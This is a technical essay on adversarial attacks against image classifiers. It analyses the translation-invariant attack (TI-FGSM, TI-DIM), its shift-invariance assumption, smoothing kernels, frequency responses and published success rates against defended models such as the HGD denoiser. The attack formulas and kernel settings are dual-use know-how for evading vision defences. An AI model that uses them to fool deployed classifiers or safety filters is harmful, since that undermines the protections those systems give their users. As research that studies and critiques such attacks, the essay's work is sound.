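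Position can matter even before the image reaches the network. The usual ImageNet procedure resizes a photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and then cuts out a 224-pixel square. Pixels outside the square have no effect on the output, so their gradient is zero. Resizing is another form of subsampling. If it halves the width, moving the original by one pixel moves the network's input by half a pixel. Resizing by copying the nearest pixel gives every skipped pixel a gradient of zero. Interpolation gives neighbouring pixels unequal weights, in a pattern that repeats across the image. Resizing also affects transfer between networks, because Inception networks take 299-pixel images and ResNet-50 takes 224-pixel images. Shrinking a perturbed image from 299 to 224 pixels turns about four pixels along each side into three and mixes neighbouring values of the perturbation.

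### Patch grids in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this step is a convolution whose kernel width and stride both equal the patch width. A one-pixel shift moves a column of pixels from every patch into its neighbour and changes all the tokens. The patches stay intact only if the image moves by a multiple of the patch width in both directions, which is one shift in 256 for 16-pixel patches. Even then, most designs add a positional encoding, numbers that mark each token's place in the image, so the same patch gives a different token in a different place. Encodings based on the distance between tokens avoid this problem for shifts by whole patches, but smaller shifts still change the tokens.

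A vision transformer passes all patches through the same weights, so the gradient inside each patch is a weighted sum of the same 16-by-16 templates. The patches don't overlap, and each pixel's gradient comes through only one token. A perturbation that follows this gradient can therefore jump at the patch boundaries, and after a small shift those jumps fall inside the patches. How strongly the grid appears in a trained transformer's gradient has to be measured, and experiments on shifts have mostly measured predicted labels instead.

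### How often a shift changes the label

Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 unperturbed ImageNet images by a single pixel, without searching for a harmful shift, and checked whether pretrained networks still gave the same label. With images cropped as in training, the label changed for roughly 5–14% of them, depending on the network. When they shrank each image to 100 pixels on its shorter side and placed it on a black background, the label changed for between 11% and nearly 30%.

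The gap between the two tests is related to what a network can learn from its training images. Random cropping places each photograph in many positions, but most ImageNet photographs have a large, centred subject. When Azulay and Weiss sorted test images by their similarity to the training set, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most similar images but changed the label of the least similar nearly 30% of the time. Perturbed images may well behave like the least similar images, because the perturbation pushes a network's features away from those of ordinary photographs. That would fit the proposal by Luo and colleagues that networks learn to tolerate moved objects without learning to tolerate moved perturbations, though Azulay and Weiss did not test this proposal.

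To measure accuracy under the worst shift, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tried 25 shifts of up to 24 pixels on each ImageNet image and counted ResNet-50 as correct only if it got all of them right. Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 60.4%, whereas a random shift lowered it only to 73.2%. Combining the shifts with rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered accuracy to 31.4%. Content lost at the edges doesn't explain the effect of shifting, because the worst shift still reduced accuracy from 73.6% to 28.0% when they trained and tested on images with a black margin that kept all the content in the frame.

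They also found that making a network resistant to pixel perturbations does not make it resistant to shifts. On MNIST, a network trained on perturbed digits classified 34.1% correctly under the worst shift of up to 3 pixels, compared with 89.8% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the two kinds of network lost similar amounts of accuracy.

Larger training sets have not solved the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, trained on images without labels. They moved the 224-pixel crop by one pixel within the 256-pixel image, so that one column of pixels dropped out and a new one entered on the other side, as when a camera turns slightly. They checked both the label and which of 1,300 pictures of the same class was most similar according to the network's internal representation. The figures below are the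 shares of images for which at least one one-pixel shift changed the result. AFC is a convolutional network designed to be invariant to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side return on the other.

| Model | Label changed | Most similar picture changed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 2.7% | 10.2% |

The paper's main figures, about 40% for the large models and 11% for AFC, refer to the retrieved picture. This is a demanding test because pictures of the same class can be almost equally similar, so a slight change may reorder them. The label is the closer comparison for adversarial perturbations, and DINOv2 does about twice as well as ResNet-50 on that measure.

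### Networks designed to be invariant

One way to fix subsampling is to choose which positions to keep based on the image's values. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) does this with adaptive polyphase sampling (APS). For a row and a stride of 2, APS compares the odd-numbered values with the even-numbered ones and keeps the set with more energy. A one-pixel shift swaps the two sets, so APS still keeps the same values. This works exactly for whole-pixel cyclic shifts, but not for half-pixel shifts, which create new values by interpolation.

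Michaeli and Soudry instead tried to remove the aliasing from a transformer. They started with XCiT, whose attention layers compare channels instead of image positions, and proved that this kind of attention is shift-equivariant. They removed the positional encoding, replaced zero padding at the borders with wrap-around padding, filtered out high frequencies before each subsampling step, and computed the nonlinear functions at a higher resolution. The table gives the small version's ImageNet accuracy on unshifted images and under the worst of 169 cyclic shifts, and the training time on eight GPUs.

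| Network | Unshifted | Whole-pixel shifts, up to 6 pixels | Half-pixel steps, up to 3 pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| XCiT with APS | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free XCiT | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version is almost as accurate but takes seven times as long to train. It was also the most robust of the tested transformers when Michaeli and Soudry moved the crop instead of wrapping the image around, although its accuracy fell more noticeably than with wraparound. No symmetry of the network can guarantee the same output for both crops, because they contain different pixels.

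Shifman and Weiss leave the network unchanged. Their method scores every possible smaller crop of the image with a fixed formula, which can even be a random filter, and sends only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. Two images one pixel apart share nearly all their crops, so the same crop usually scores highest in both. With DINOv2, the share of labels that a one-pixel shift could change fell from 6.6% to 1.2%, and accuracy dropped from 84.1% to 82.4%.

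Ordinary training also rewards networks for using position. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, put the positional encoding back into a small alias-free XCiT. This raised accuracy on unshifted images from 70.6% to 71.4%, but accuracy under random cyclic shifts was 70.3%. When they gradually removed the encoding during training, accuracy was 71.1% with or without shifts. They suggest that strict invariance is slightly wrong for photographs, which have borders and don't wrap around.

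### Aliasing and adversarial robustness

If attacks exploit aliasing, removing it should make a network harder to fool. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tested this by blurring before each subsampling step and using a modified ReLU that lets at least 60% of each feature map through. They attacked the defended network with 20 steps of PGD, using its own gradients. The accuracies below are for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with the L-infinity limit given in brightness levels. Adversarial training means training on perturbed images.

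| Limit ε | Ordinary network | Anti-aliased | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 93.6% | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 61.7% | 74.7% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 63.9% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 42.1% |

The protection is large against tiny perturbations but nearly gone at ε = 8, half the limit common in transfer experiments. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel photographs, clean accuracy fell from 66.6% to 48.5%, and at ε = 8 the anti-aliased network classified 0.3% of images correctly. Aliasing also doesn't explain all the gains, since blurring without the modified ReLU did much worse on ResNet-50. The 20-step attack was fairly light, and a longer one might lower the accuracy figures further.

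Other results also suggest that aliasing matters, but they don't settle how much. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski and Keuper, 2023) reports that a pooling layer designed to avoid aliasing makes networks more robust to attacks, with similar accuracy on clean images. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022), aliasing increased when adversarial training with FGSM collapsed, leaving a network that resisted little except FGSM itself. This is a correlation, so the collapse could have caused the aliasing. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) covers random noise instead of attacks, and found that average pooling near the input brought most of the benefit, while anti-aliasing the later layers added little. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba likewise got most of their gains from the first two or three of five blocks, where feature maps are still large.

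They also published a few of the perturbations. Those for anti-aliased networks follow the edges in the picture more closely than those for ordinary networks, which look more like noise. This is how perturbations would look if the gradient depended less on the stride grid and more on the image, and such a gradient should also move with the image better. But they did not shift any perturbed images, so their experiments don't show whether these perturbations survive a shift better.

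## From averaging over translated images to one smoothed gradient

Dong and colleagues presented the kernel method in 2019 as a shortcut for averaging gradients over many shifted copies of an image. Their derivation is exact except for the assumption that a classifier's gradient stays in place when the image moves. This is true of a linear classifier, and averaging produces smoothing only if it holds. They justified the assumption by appealing to shift-invariance, but in a perfectly shift-invariant classifier the gradient moves with the image.

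### The averaged objective

Their aim was to fool defended models, which perturbations from undefended surrogates seldom did. They compared heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each model's prediction. Three undefended models relied on similar regions, while four defended ones relied on different regions. A perturbation computed for a single image, they argued, depends too closely on the surrogate's regions and on its gradient at that one point. (Small shifts can address only part of this problem. Seven pixels is about 2% of the width of a 299-pixel image, too little to move a perturbation from a dog's ear to its muzzle.)

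They therefore looked for a perturbed image x that has a high loss in many positions at once:

maximise F(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y)

Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, where i and j each range from −k to k. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1, and larger shifts get smaller weights so that the perturbation still works well on the unshifted image. The size of the perturbation is limited by ε, as usual.

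To raise F, an attacker needs its gradient with respect to the unshifted pixels. Suppose the image moves three pixels to the right. The pixel from column 10 now sits in column 13, so the effect of changing it appears in column 13 of the new gradient. Each gradient therefore has to move back by the same amount before the attacker adds it to the others:

∇F(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(∇J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y))

This is the chain rule, and it requires only that the network's loss has a gradient. But averaging over all the shifts takes a lot of computation. There are (2k + 1)² of them, or 225 for k = 7 and 441 for k = 10, the largest value Dong and colleagues considered. With k = 7, a ten-step attack would compute 2,250 gradients for each image instead of ten. Dong and colleagues noted that an attacker could process a small random sample of the shifted copies, as expectation over transformation does, but they proposed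 using a single gradient.

### The assumption in equation 8

The saving comes from what they number equation 8:

∇J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y) ≈ ∇J(x, y)

The two sides have to agree pixel by pixel. The gradient's value in column 13 must be about the same before and after the shift, even though a different part of the picture now lies there. If so, the attacker can put the unshifted gradient into every term of the sum:

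∇F(x) ≈ Σ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(∇J(x, y))

The right-hand side is a weighted average of copies of one gradient, each displaced by a different amount. That is a convolution. The kernel W is a grid of 2k + 1 by 2k + 1 numbers, and each entry is the weight of the opposite shift. With symmetric weights the reversal makes no difference. Added to FGSM, this gives TI-FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇J(x, y))

In the iterative versions, TI-MI-FGSM and TI-DIM, the attack smooths the gradient in the same way at every step and otherwise proceeds as before.

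Dong and colleagues called equation 8 "a mild assumption". Convolutional networks are supposed to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that real networks don't do this exactly, but assumed that they nearly do for shifts of up to 10 pixels. A slightly shifted image is then almost the same input as the original, and they inferred that it has almost the same gradient too. That inference is wrong, because two images can have the same loss and quite different gradients.

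### What exact shift-invariance implies

The objection is simple, though papers on these attacks don't seem to have raised it. If the shifts are circular (wrap-around) and the classifier is exactly shift-invariant, then J(T(x), y) = J(x, y) for every image and every shift, so every loss in the averaged objective equals J(x, y). Since the weights add up to 1, F is the same function as J and has the same gradient. An attacker who computed all 225 gradients and averaged them with these weights would therefore get the plain, unsmoothed gradient.

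The terms of the sum give the same answer. Differentiating both sides of J(T(x), y) = J(x, y) with respect to x gives

T⁻¹(∇J(T(x), y)) = ∇J(x, y), or ∇J(T(x), y) = T(∇J(x, y))

The gradient at the shifted image is the original gradient, shifted. Shifting it back recovers the original gradient, so the average is over 225 identical gradients.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, prove this behaviour of gradients for a class of transformations that includes every rearrangement of pixels, and so every circular shift. *On the implicit regularization of Langevin dynamics with projected noise* (2026) has a three-line proof. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) adds that a whole step of gradient descent on an invariant loss moves with the input. The same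 holds for the attacks discussed here, because taking signs, clipping and adding momentum all treat every pixel position alike. On an exactly shift-invariant surrogate, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM would compute the same perturbation wherever the picture was placed, and that perturbation would keep its full effect on the surrogate under any circular shift, without averaging or smoothing.

The five-pixel gradient 3, −1, 2, 4, −3, used earlier to introduce convolution, illustrates both cases. The shifts are one pixel left, none and one pixel right, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, and the row wraps around.

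| Shift of the image | Gradient moves with the image | The same, shifted back | Gradient stays in place | The same, shifted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One left | −1, 2, 4, −3, 3 | 3, −1, 2, 4, −3 | 3, −1, 2, 4, −3 | −3, 3, −1, 2, 4 |
| None | 3, −1, 2, 4, −3 | 3, −1, 2, 4, −3 | 3, −1, 2, 4, −3 | 3, −1, 2, 4, −3 |
| One right | −3, 3, −1, 2, 4 | 3, −1, 2, 4, −3 | 3, −1, 2, 4, −3 | −1, 2, 4, −3, 3 |
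| Weighted average | | 3, −1, 2, 4, −3 | | 0.5, 0.75, 1.75, 1.75, 0.25 |

The kernel method returns the bottom right-hand row in both cases. Its values are all positive, so TI-FGSM brightens all five pixels, whereas plain FGSM darkens the second and the last. Multiplying each perturbation by the gradient at each shift gives the average rise in the loss, to a first approximation:

| | Plain FGSM | TI-FGSM |
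|---|---|---|
| Gradient moves with the image | 13ε | 5ε |
| Gradient stays in place | 3ε | 5ε |

Smoothing helps if the gradient stays in place when the image shifts. In that case, plain FGSM gains 13ε on the unshifted row but loses 5ε or 9ε after a shift, and TI-FGSM does better on average. If the gradient moves with the image, smoothing removes more than half the gain and has no benefit.

A linear loss satisfies equation 8 exactly, so the kernel method is exact for such a loss. But a linear loss is not shift-invariant unless all its weights are equal. More generally, equation 8 and exact invariance can both hold only if shifting the gradient leaves it unchanged. For one-pixel shifts, every value must then equal its neighbour's, so the gradient is constant within each colour channel. The attack would brighten or darken each channel evenly, and convolving the gradient with the kernel would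 not change it.

Both could still hold approximately if the gradient varied slowly enough. A 15 by 15 kernel reaches at most seven pixels along one axis. If the gradient is a single wave that repeats every 100 pixels, the correlation between the original and a copy shifted by seven pixels is about 0.9. If it repeats every 15 pixels, the correlation is −0.98, so the shifted gradient is nearly the opposite of the original.

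A slowly varying gradient doesn't make the argument work, though, because it leaves the kernel little to smooth. Smoothing changes the gradient by the weighted average of the differences between its shifted copies and the original. In a shift-invariant classifier, each difference is as long as the error in equation 8 for that shift. A weighted average of vectors can't be longer than the weighted average of their lengths, so the kernel changes the gradient by no more than the average error in the assumption behind it. If that assumption is nearly right, the kernel barely changes the gradient.

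Ordinary shifts lose pixels at the edges instead of wrapping them around, so the argument is weaker near the border. But only about 9% of the pixels in a 299×299 image lie within seven pixels of an edge, and the kernel smooths the rest of the gradient just as much.

### The evidence from loss surfaces

To support their assumption, Dong and colleagues shifted 1,000 images by −10 to 10 pixels along each axis and fed them to four undefended networks: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet v2-152. For each network, they averaged the loss over the images at each of the 441 positions and plotted the averages as a surface. The surfaces were generally smooth, so the researchers concluded that shift-invariance almost holds within this range, and that a network can treat a shifted image as almost the same input as the original.

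Averaging over 1,000 images hides much of how a shift affects each one. If a shift raised the loss for half the images and lowered it by the same amount for the other half, the surface would stay flat. Random changes of typical size 1 would move the average by only about 0.03. Shifts do affect individual images, as the label changes in Azulay and Weiss's tests showed.

Even a flat loss surface for every image would reveal little about the gradients. Shifting an image changes its pixels in particular ways, whereas the gradient describes the effect of changing each pixel value separately. A flat surface means that the changes made by shifting have little total effect on the loss. The rest of the gradient could still stay in place, move or change completely.

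The linear loss with the alternating gradient, from the earlier one-dimensional example, illustrates this. For the clean image 5, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9, the loss is 5 − 5 + 5 − 5 + 9 − 9 + 9 − 9 = 0. It stays 0 after a circular shift of any size, because the image has no component that alternates from pixel to pixel. The loss surface is flat, and equation 8 holds exactly. Adding the FGSM perturbation raises the loss to 8ε, and a one-pixel shift of the perturbed image changes it to −8ε, so the loss is no longer shift-invariant once the image is perturbed.

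If the loss were truly translation-invariant, the clean image would produce the same flat surface, but the gradient would shift with the image. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a gradient that shifts from one that stays fixed. It also used only unperturbed images. An iterative attack computes every gradient after the first on an image it has already perturbed, and the cropping and padding experiments showed how sensitive such images are to small shifts.

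### Gradients of nearly invariant networks

A direct test would compute the gradients at an image and at a shifted copy, then compare them without realignment and again after shifting the second gradient back. High similarity without realignment would support equation 8, while high similarity after shifting back would mean that the gradient shifts with the image.

Crabbé and van der Schaar used a measure of the second kind, the average cosine similarity between the explanation of a moved input and the original input's explanation moved in the same way. A score of 1 means that the explanation follows the input exactly. Using circular shifts of small pictures of clothes, they compared an exactly invariant convolutional network with variants whose final layer had separate weights for each position. Training on randomly shifted images had made one variant's predictions almost invariant, but its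 heat maps followed the picture much less faithfully than this would suggest.

They measured raw gradients in a network designed for rotations and reflections. Its predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, but its gradient stopped moving consistently with the image. They warn against assuming a linear relationship between the two. These were small networks, and the second experiment involved no shifts, so the results don't show how closely an ImageNet classifier's gradient follows a shifted photograph. They do show that a nearly constant output doesn't reliably indicate how the gradient behaves, which weakens any inference from the loss surfaces in either direction.

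This also limits the objection from exact invariance. Real networks subsample, pad their borders and respond to the position of the pixel grid, so we should not expect their gradients to move exactly with the image. The gradients are also unlikely to stay in place, since a gradient that does not follow the image may have changed into a different one.

The gradient at a shifted image can be treated as a sum of three parts: one that moves with the picture, one that stays fixed on the pixel grid, and one that changes with every shift. Averaging gradients from images that were actually shifted preserves the first part, smooths the second, and shrinks the third as it would any noise. The kernel method uses only one gradient and smooths all three parts.

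For the changing part, the kernel may be a good substitute. Averaging 225 unrelated patterns with equal weights reduces their typical size by a factor of 15, the square root of 225. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 15 by 15 block does the same for a single pattern whose values vary independently from pixel to pixel. However, the kernel removes fine detail from the moving part that actually shifting the images would preserve. Whether that detail matters depends on how much of it the victim's gradient shares. If the shared part is mostly coarse, a smoothed gradient could transfer well even where equation 8 is badly wrong.

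### Shifting the images instead

If equation 8 were accurate, sampling translations would have little advantage over using the kernel. Both methods would estimate the same average, but a small sample of shifts would introduce random error, while the kernel would cover every shift at once.

In practice the sampled version seems to work better. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks, in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. For the translation-invariant method they shifted the input images, which they describe as "more effective than its suggested approximation which convolves gradients". They shifted each image at random by up to three pixels in either direction. The approximation they meant uses a 7 by 7 Gaussian kernel, which covers the same range.

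The remark deserves some weight, because it comes from people who implemented both versions and had no method of their own to favor. But they support it only by referring to several earlier implementations. They did not publish a side-by-side comparison, so it is unknown how large the difference is or whether it holds for every kind of victim model. Their main comparisons used undefended victims, whereas Dong and colleagues designed the kernel method mainly for defended ones.

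A better result for sampled translations also does not prove that equation 8 causes the difference. Randomly changing the input at each step may reduce overfitting to the surrogate for reasons largely unrelated to the average gradient, as DIM's random resizing appears to do. Still, one would expect this result if part of the gradient shifts with the image and the kernel blurs that part.

The kernel also doesn't always save computation. Li and colleagues processed only one altered copy of the image per step, so their version needed as many gradients as the kernel method. The averaging takes place over the course of the attack. In their 100-step attacks, each of the 49 whole-pixel shifts of up to three pixels would come up about twice on average. The kernel does save a good deal of work in shorter attacks. A ten-step attack with shifts of up to seven pixels can sample at most ten of the 225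 positions, and a one-step attack can sample only one unless it computes extra gradients.

### The kernel as a filter

Smoothing the gradient proved useful before anyone derived it from shifted images. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes the entries of a team that won two parts of that year's Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses. In the part where an attack had to produce a particular wrong label, the team first optimised perturbations over random transformations. These transferred to other models, but computing them took longer than the rules allowed. Smoothing the gradient also made perturbations transfer, and it was fast enough, which the team called surprising. Their final entry combined the two methods and did better still, so smoothing helped even alongside random transformations, at least with the few samples the time limit permitted.

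In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) describe the winning filter as a two-dimensional Gaussian and test why it might work. They broke perturbations into cosine waves of different spatial frequencies and let the attack use only some of them. In one setting, the attack could use 128 by 128 components out of 299 by 299, about 18%. They compared the lowest frequencies with middle ones, high ones and a random selection.

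The low frequencies always did better than the other selections, so the benefit came from which frequencies remained. Giving the attack fewer patterns to choose from might also reduce overfitting to the surrogate, but every selection does that. When Sharma and colleagues smoothed the perturbation with a spatial filter, or shrank it and enlarged it again, the results were similar to those for low frequencies. Removing the high frequencies improved on an unrestricted attack only against defended victims. The experiment did not require the attack to average over shifted images.

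Their formulation also leads to a smoothed gradient without equation 8. Suppose an attacker decides to add only smoothed patterns to the image, and so maximises J(x + W ∗ δ, y) over the unsmoothed pattern δ. With a symmetric kernel and circular edges, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to δ as

W ∗ ∇J(x + W ∗ δ, y)

This is exact for any network with a gradient, whether or not it is shift-invariant. At the first step, when δ is zero, it is the same smoothed gradient that TI-FGSM uses. TI-FGSM then takes the sign of that gradient and adds the resulting pattern of +ε and −ε directly, so its perturbation still has sharp edges where the sign changes. The attack derived here would instead smooth the pattern again before adding it. The kernel method is therefore close to an attack that searches for coarse patterns, which an attacker can have good reasons to prefer even if the surrogate's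 gradient moves with every shift.

*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) still gives the 2019 explanation, describing the convolution as an approximation to optimising over translated inputs, but it changes the kernel for a reason unrelated to translation. A fixed kernel produces the same texture everywhere, which people notice more in some parts of a picture than in others, so the new attack varies the kernel with the image. In rough areas the weights become nearly uniform, on the grounds that more texture is acceptable there. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the new operation is not technically translation-invariant and keeps the name only because of its origin.

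In the original derivation, each kernel entry is the weight of one shift of the whole image, so the same kernel has to apply at every pixel. A kernel that varies between pixels can't be derived this way, but it still makes sense as a filter on the gradient, as does the fixed kernel. An attacker can choose either kind like any other filter, by trying several and counting how many of the perturbed images the victim model misclassifies.

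## The smoothing kernel: shape, size and effect on the attack

The kernel determines how much of the gradient's fine detail survives until the attack takes the sign. Dong and colleagues tried three shapes, each a square grid of 2k + 1 by 2k + 1 weights. If i and j are the vertical and horizontal distances from the centre, the weights are:

- uniform: Wᵢⱼ = 1/(2k + 1)²
- linear: Wᵢⱼ proportional to (1 − |i|/(k + 1)) · (1 − |j|/(k + 1))
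- Gaussian: Wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−(i² + j²)/(2σ²))

Dividing the linear and Gaussian weights by their total makes them add up to 1. The linear kernel's denominator is unclear in the paper's typesetting, but Dong and colleagues print it as k + 1 on their conference poster. The uniform kernel gives a seven-pixel shift as much weight as no shift, while the other two give smaller shifts more weight.

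Each of these kernels is the product of a row of weights and a column of weights, so an attacker can smooth along the rows and then along the columns. For a 15 by 15 kernel, this takes 30 multiplications per gradient value instead of 225. Either way, smoothing takes little computation compared with calculating the gradient.

### Where the convolution goes

The attack smooths each gradient as soon as backpropagation has produced it, before doing anything else with it. In TI-FGSM the sign comes next. TI-BIM repeats this with short steps:

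xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇J(xₜ, y))

TI-MI-FGSM smooths first, then normalises, adds momentum and takes the sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (W ∗ ∇J(xₜ, y)) / ‖W ∗ ∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

TI-DIM does the same, except that it computes the gradient through DIM's random resizing and padding. Dong and colleagues took the usual ten steps with ε = 16 and applied the random resizing with probability 0.7. They left TI-BIM out of their experiments because BIM's perturbations transfer poorly.

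Convolution is linear, so smoothing the running sum of gradients would give nearly the same result as summing smoothed gradients. The results would differ slightly because the attack normalises each gradient before adding it to the sum. Normalising after smoothing gives every step's smoothed gradient the same total size. If the attack normalised first, smoothing would then remove most of any gradient made up mainly of fine detail, and that gradient would contribute less to the sum.

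Smoothing after taking the sign of the gradient would be a different attack. A strong fine-scale pattern in the gradient would already have determined the signs, and averaging values of +1 and −1 would leave most pixels changing by less than the limit allows.

### Frequency response

Away from the borders, smoothing a wave changes its height but not its frequency. The factor by which the height changes is the kernel's frequency response. For a Gaussian it is

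H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where f is the spatial frequency. Setting H(f) to ½ gives f = √(ln 2 / 2)/(πσ), or about 0.187/σ. A Gaussian with σ = 2 therefore halves a pattern that repeats about every 11 pixels. It has much less effect on coarser patterns and nearly removes those that repeat every four pixels or less.

For a uniform kernel n pixels wide, the response at frequency f is sin(πnf)/(n · sin(πf)), which can be negative. A negative response swaps light and dark stripes. With n = 15, this happens to stripes that repeat every 7.5 to 15 pixels. The linear kernel's response can't be negative, because a triangle of 2k + 1 weights is a uniform row of k + 1 weights convolved with itself, which makes its response a square.

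The width of the Gaussian kernel is uncertain because Dong and colleagues describe it in two incompatible ways. They set σ = k/√3 "to make the radius of the kernel be 3σ". For a 15 by 15 kernel, k is 7, so this formula gives σ = 4.04 pixels and a radius of about 1.7σ. A radius of 3σ requires σ = k/3, or 2.33 pixels.

Published code follows the 3σ description. thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.tta* is part of ARES, an attack library developed at Tsinghua University, where Dong and colleagues worked. Its kernel function spaces the weights evenly from −3σ to +3σ. Fifteen weights have 14 gaps, so one pixel is 6σ/14 and σ is 2.33 pixels. Torchattacks, a separate library, has a default kernel length of 15 and also sets the Gaussian's radius to three standard deviations. Dong and colleagues probably used the narrower kernel in their experiments, although their formula gives the wider one.

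The choice of kernel makes a considerable difference. The table shows how each 15 by 15 kernel affects vertical stripes, with the Gaussian cut off at seven pixels. A minus sign means the stripes come out reversed.

| Kernel | Weight seven pixels from the centre, relative to the centre | Spacing of stripes reduced to half | What remains of stripes repeating every 10 pixels | What remains of a one-pixel alternation |
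|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 25 pixels | −22% | −7% |
| Linear | 12.5% | 18 pixels | 6% | 0% |
| Gaussian, σ = 4.04 | 22% | 19 pixels | 1% | −2% |
| Gaussian, σ = 2.33 | 1% | 12 pixels | 34% | 0% |

The wider Gaussian is close to the linear kernel, while the narrower one keeps ten-pixel stripes at a third of their strength. The other kernels nearly remove or reverse these stripes. An attack that follows the paper's formula therefore differs noticeably from one that uses the libraries.

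### A gradient with fine and coarse detail

A one-dimensional example shows how smoothing can make a perturbation weaker but more tolerant of shifts. Suppose the gradient is the sum of two patterns: an alternation of +3 and −3 from pixel to pixel, and blocks of eight pixels that alternate between +1 and −1. It then repeats these 16 values:

4, −2, 4, −2, 4, −2, 4, −2, 2, −4, 2, −4, 2, −4, 2, −4

The alternation is stronger than the blocks, so it determines the sign of every gradient entry. The entries have an average size of 3, so a plain sign step raises the loss by 3ε per pixel. If the perturbation then shifts by one pixel while the gradient stays in place, its sign is opposite to the alternation's at every pixel, and it lowers the loss by 3ε per pixel.

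The kernel ¼, ½, ¼ removes the alternation. It preserves the blocks but halves the values at their edge pixels, which the sign step then restores to the full ε. Along the row, the perturbation is now +ε for eight pixels and −ε for the next eight. When aligned, it gains only ε per pixel, because the alternation no longer contributes. After a one-pixel shift, the gain falls to 0.75ε per pixel, which matches the earlier formula for blocks of eight.

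A uniform kernel of three weights reduces the alternation to a third of its strength and reverses its sign. At a pixel where the alternation is +3, for example, the average of −3, +3 and −3 is −1. The blocks also have strength 1, so the two patterns cancel at six of every 16 pixels. At the other ten, the sign step takes the sign of the reversed alternation.

| Kernel | Gain per pixel when aligned | Gain after a one-pixel shift |
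|---|---|---|
| None | 3ε | −3ε |
| ¼, ½, ¼ | 1ε | 0.75ε |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | −1.5ε | 2.25ε |

The uniform kernel produces a perturbation that raises the loss after a shift in either direction but *lowers* it on the unshifted image. This is still the best perturbation when all three positions have equal weight. Its average gain is 1ε, compared with 0.83ε for the perturbation from ¼, ½, ¼. Dong and colleagues made the weights fall with distance to keep the attack effective on the unshifted image.

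Real gradients combine many patterns. As a rough guide, suppose the gradient's values were independent across pixels and normally distributed. A plain sign step would then change direction about every two pixels along a row and gain nothing on average after a one-pixel shift. Smoothing the gradient with a 15 by 15 Gaussian kernel (σ = 2.33) would make the step change direction about every ten pixels. Compared with the aligned plain step, the smoothed step would gain only 24% as much when aligned, but still 22% as much after a one-pixel shift. Smoothing would reduce the aligned gain less for gradients with more coarse structure.

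All of these figures assume, like equation 8, that the gradient stays in place when the image moves.

### Shape and size in the 2019 experiments

To compare the shapes, Dong and colleagues computed perturbations for 1,000 images on Inception v3, using 15 by 15 kernels, and tested them on eight defences. One was the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), a network that cleans the image before a classifier sees it. It had won the defence competition in 2017. These are the success rates against HGD:

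| Attack | No smoothing | Uniform | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.1% | 15.7% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 6.9% | 21.7% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| DIM | 9.7% | 24.1% | 35.6% | 38.3% |

Even the uniform kernel more than doubled DIM's success rate, and switching to a Gaussian raised it by about the same amount again. The ranking was similar across the eight defences, with TI-DIM's success rate averaging 29.8% for the uniform kernel, 40.0% for the linear one and 41.1% for the Gaussian.

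The gap between the linear and Gaussian kernels is too small to show which is better. With 1,000 images, sampling alone gives each success rate a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The ranking also depends on the attack. The linear kernel did better than the Gaussian against all eight defences when added to FGSM, but worse against seven of them when added to DIM. Dong and colleagues chose the Gaussian for their other experiments.

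They interpreted the uniform kernel's poor results as support for giving large shifts less weight. The 16-pixel example shows how large shifts could hurt the attack, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because a uniform kernel of the same length also smooths more heavily. It halves the strength of stripes that repeat every 25 pixels, instead of every 18 or fewer. A fairer comparison would use a uniform kernel 11 pixels wide, which smooths the same stripes by half as the 15-pixel linear kernel. If it still did worse, the cause would be its shape rather than the amount of smoothing.

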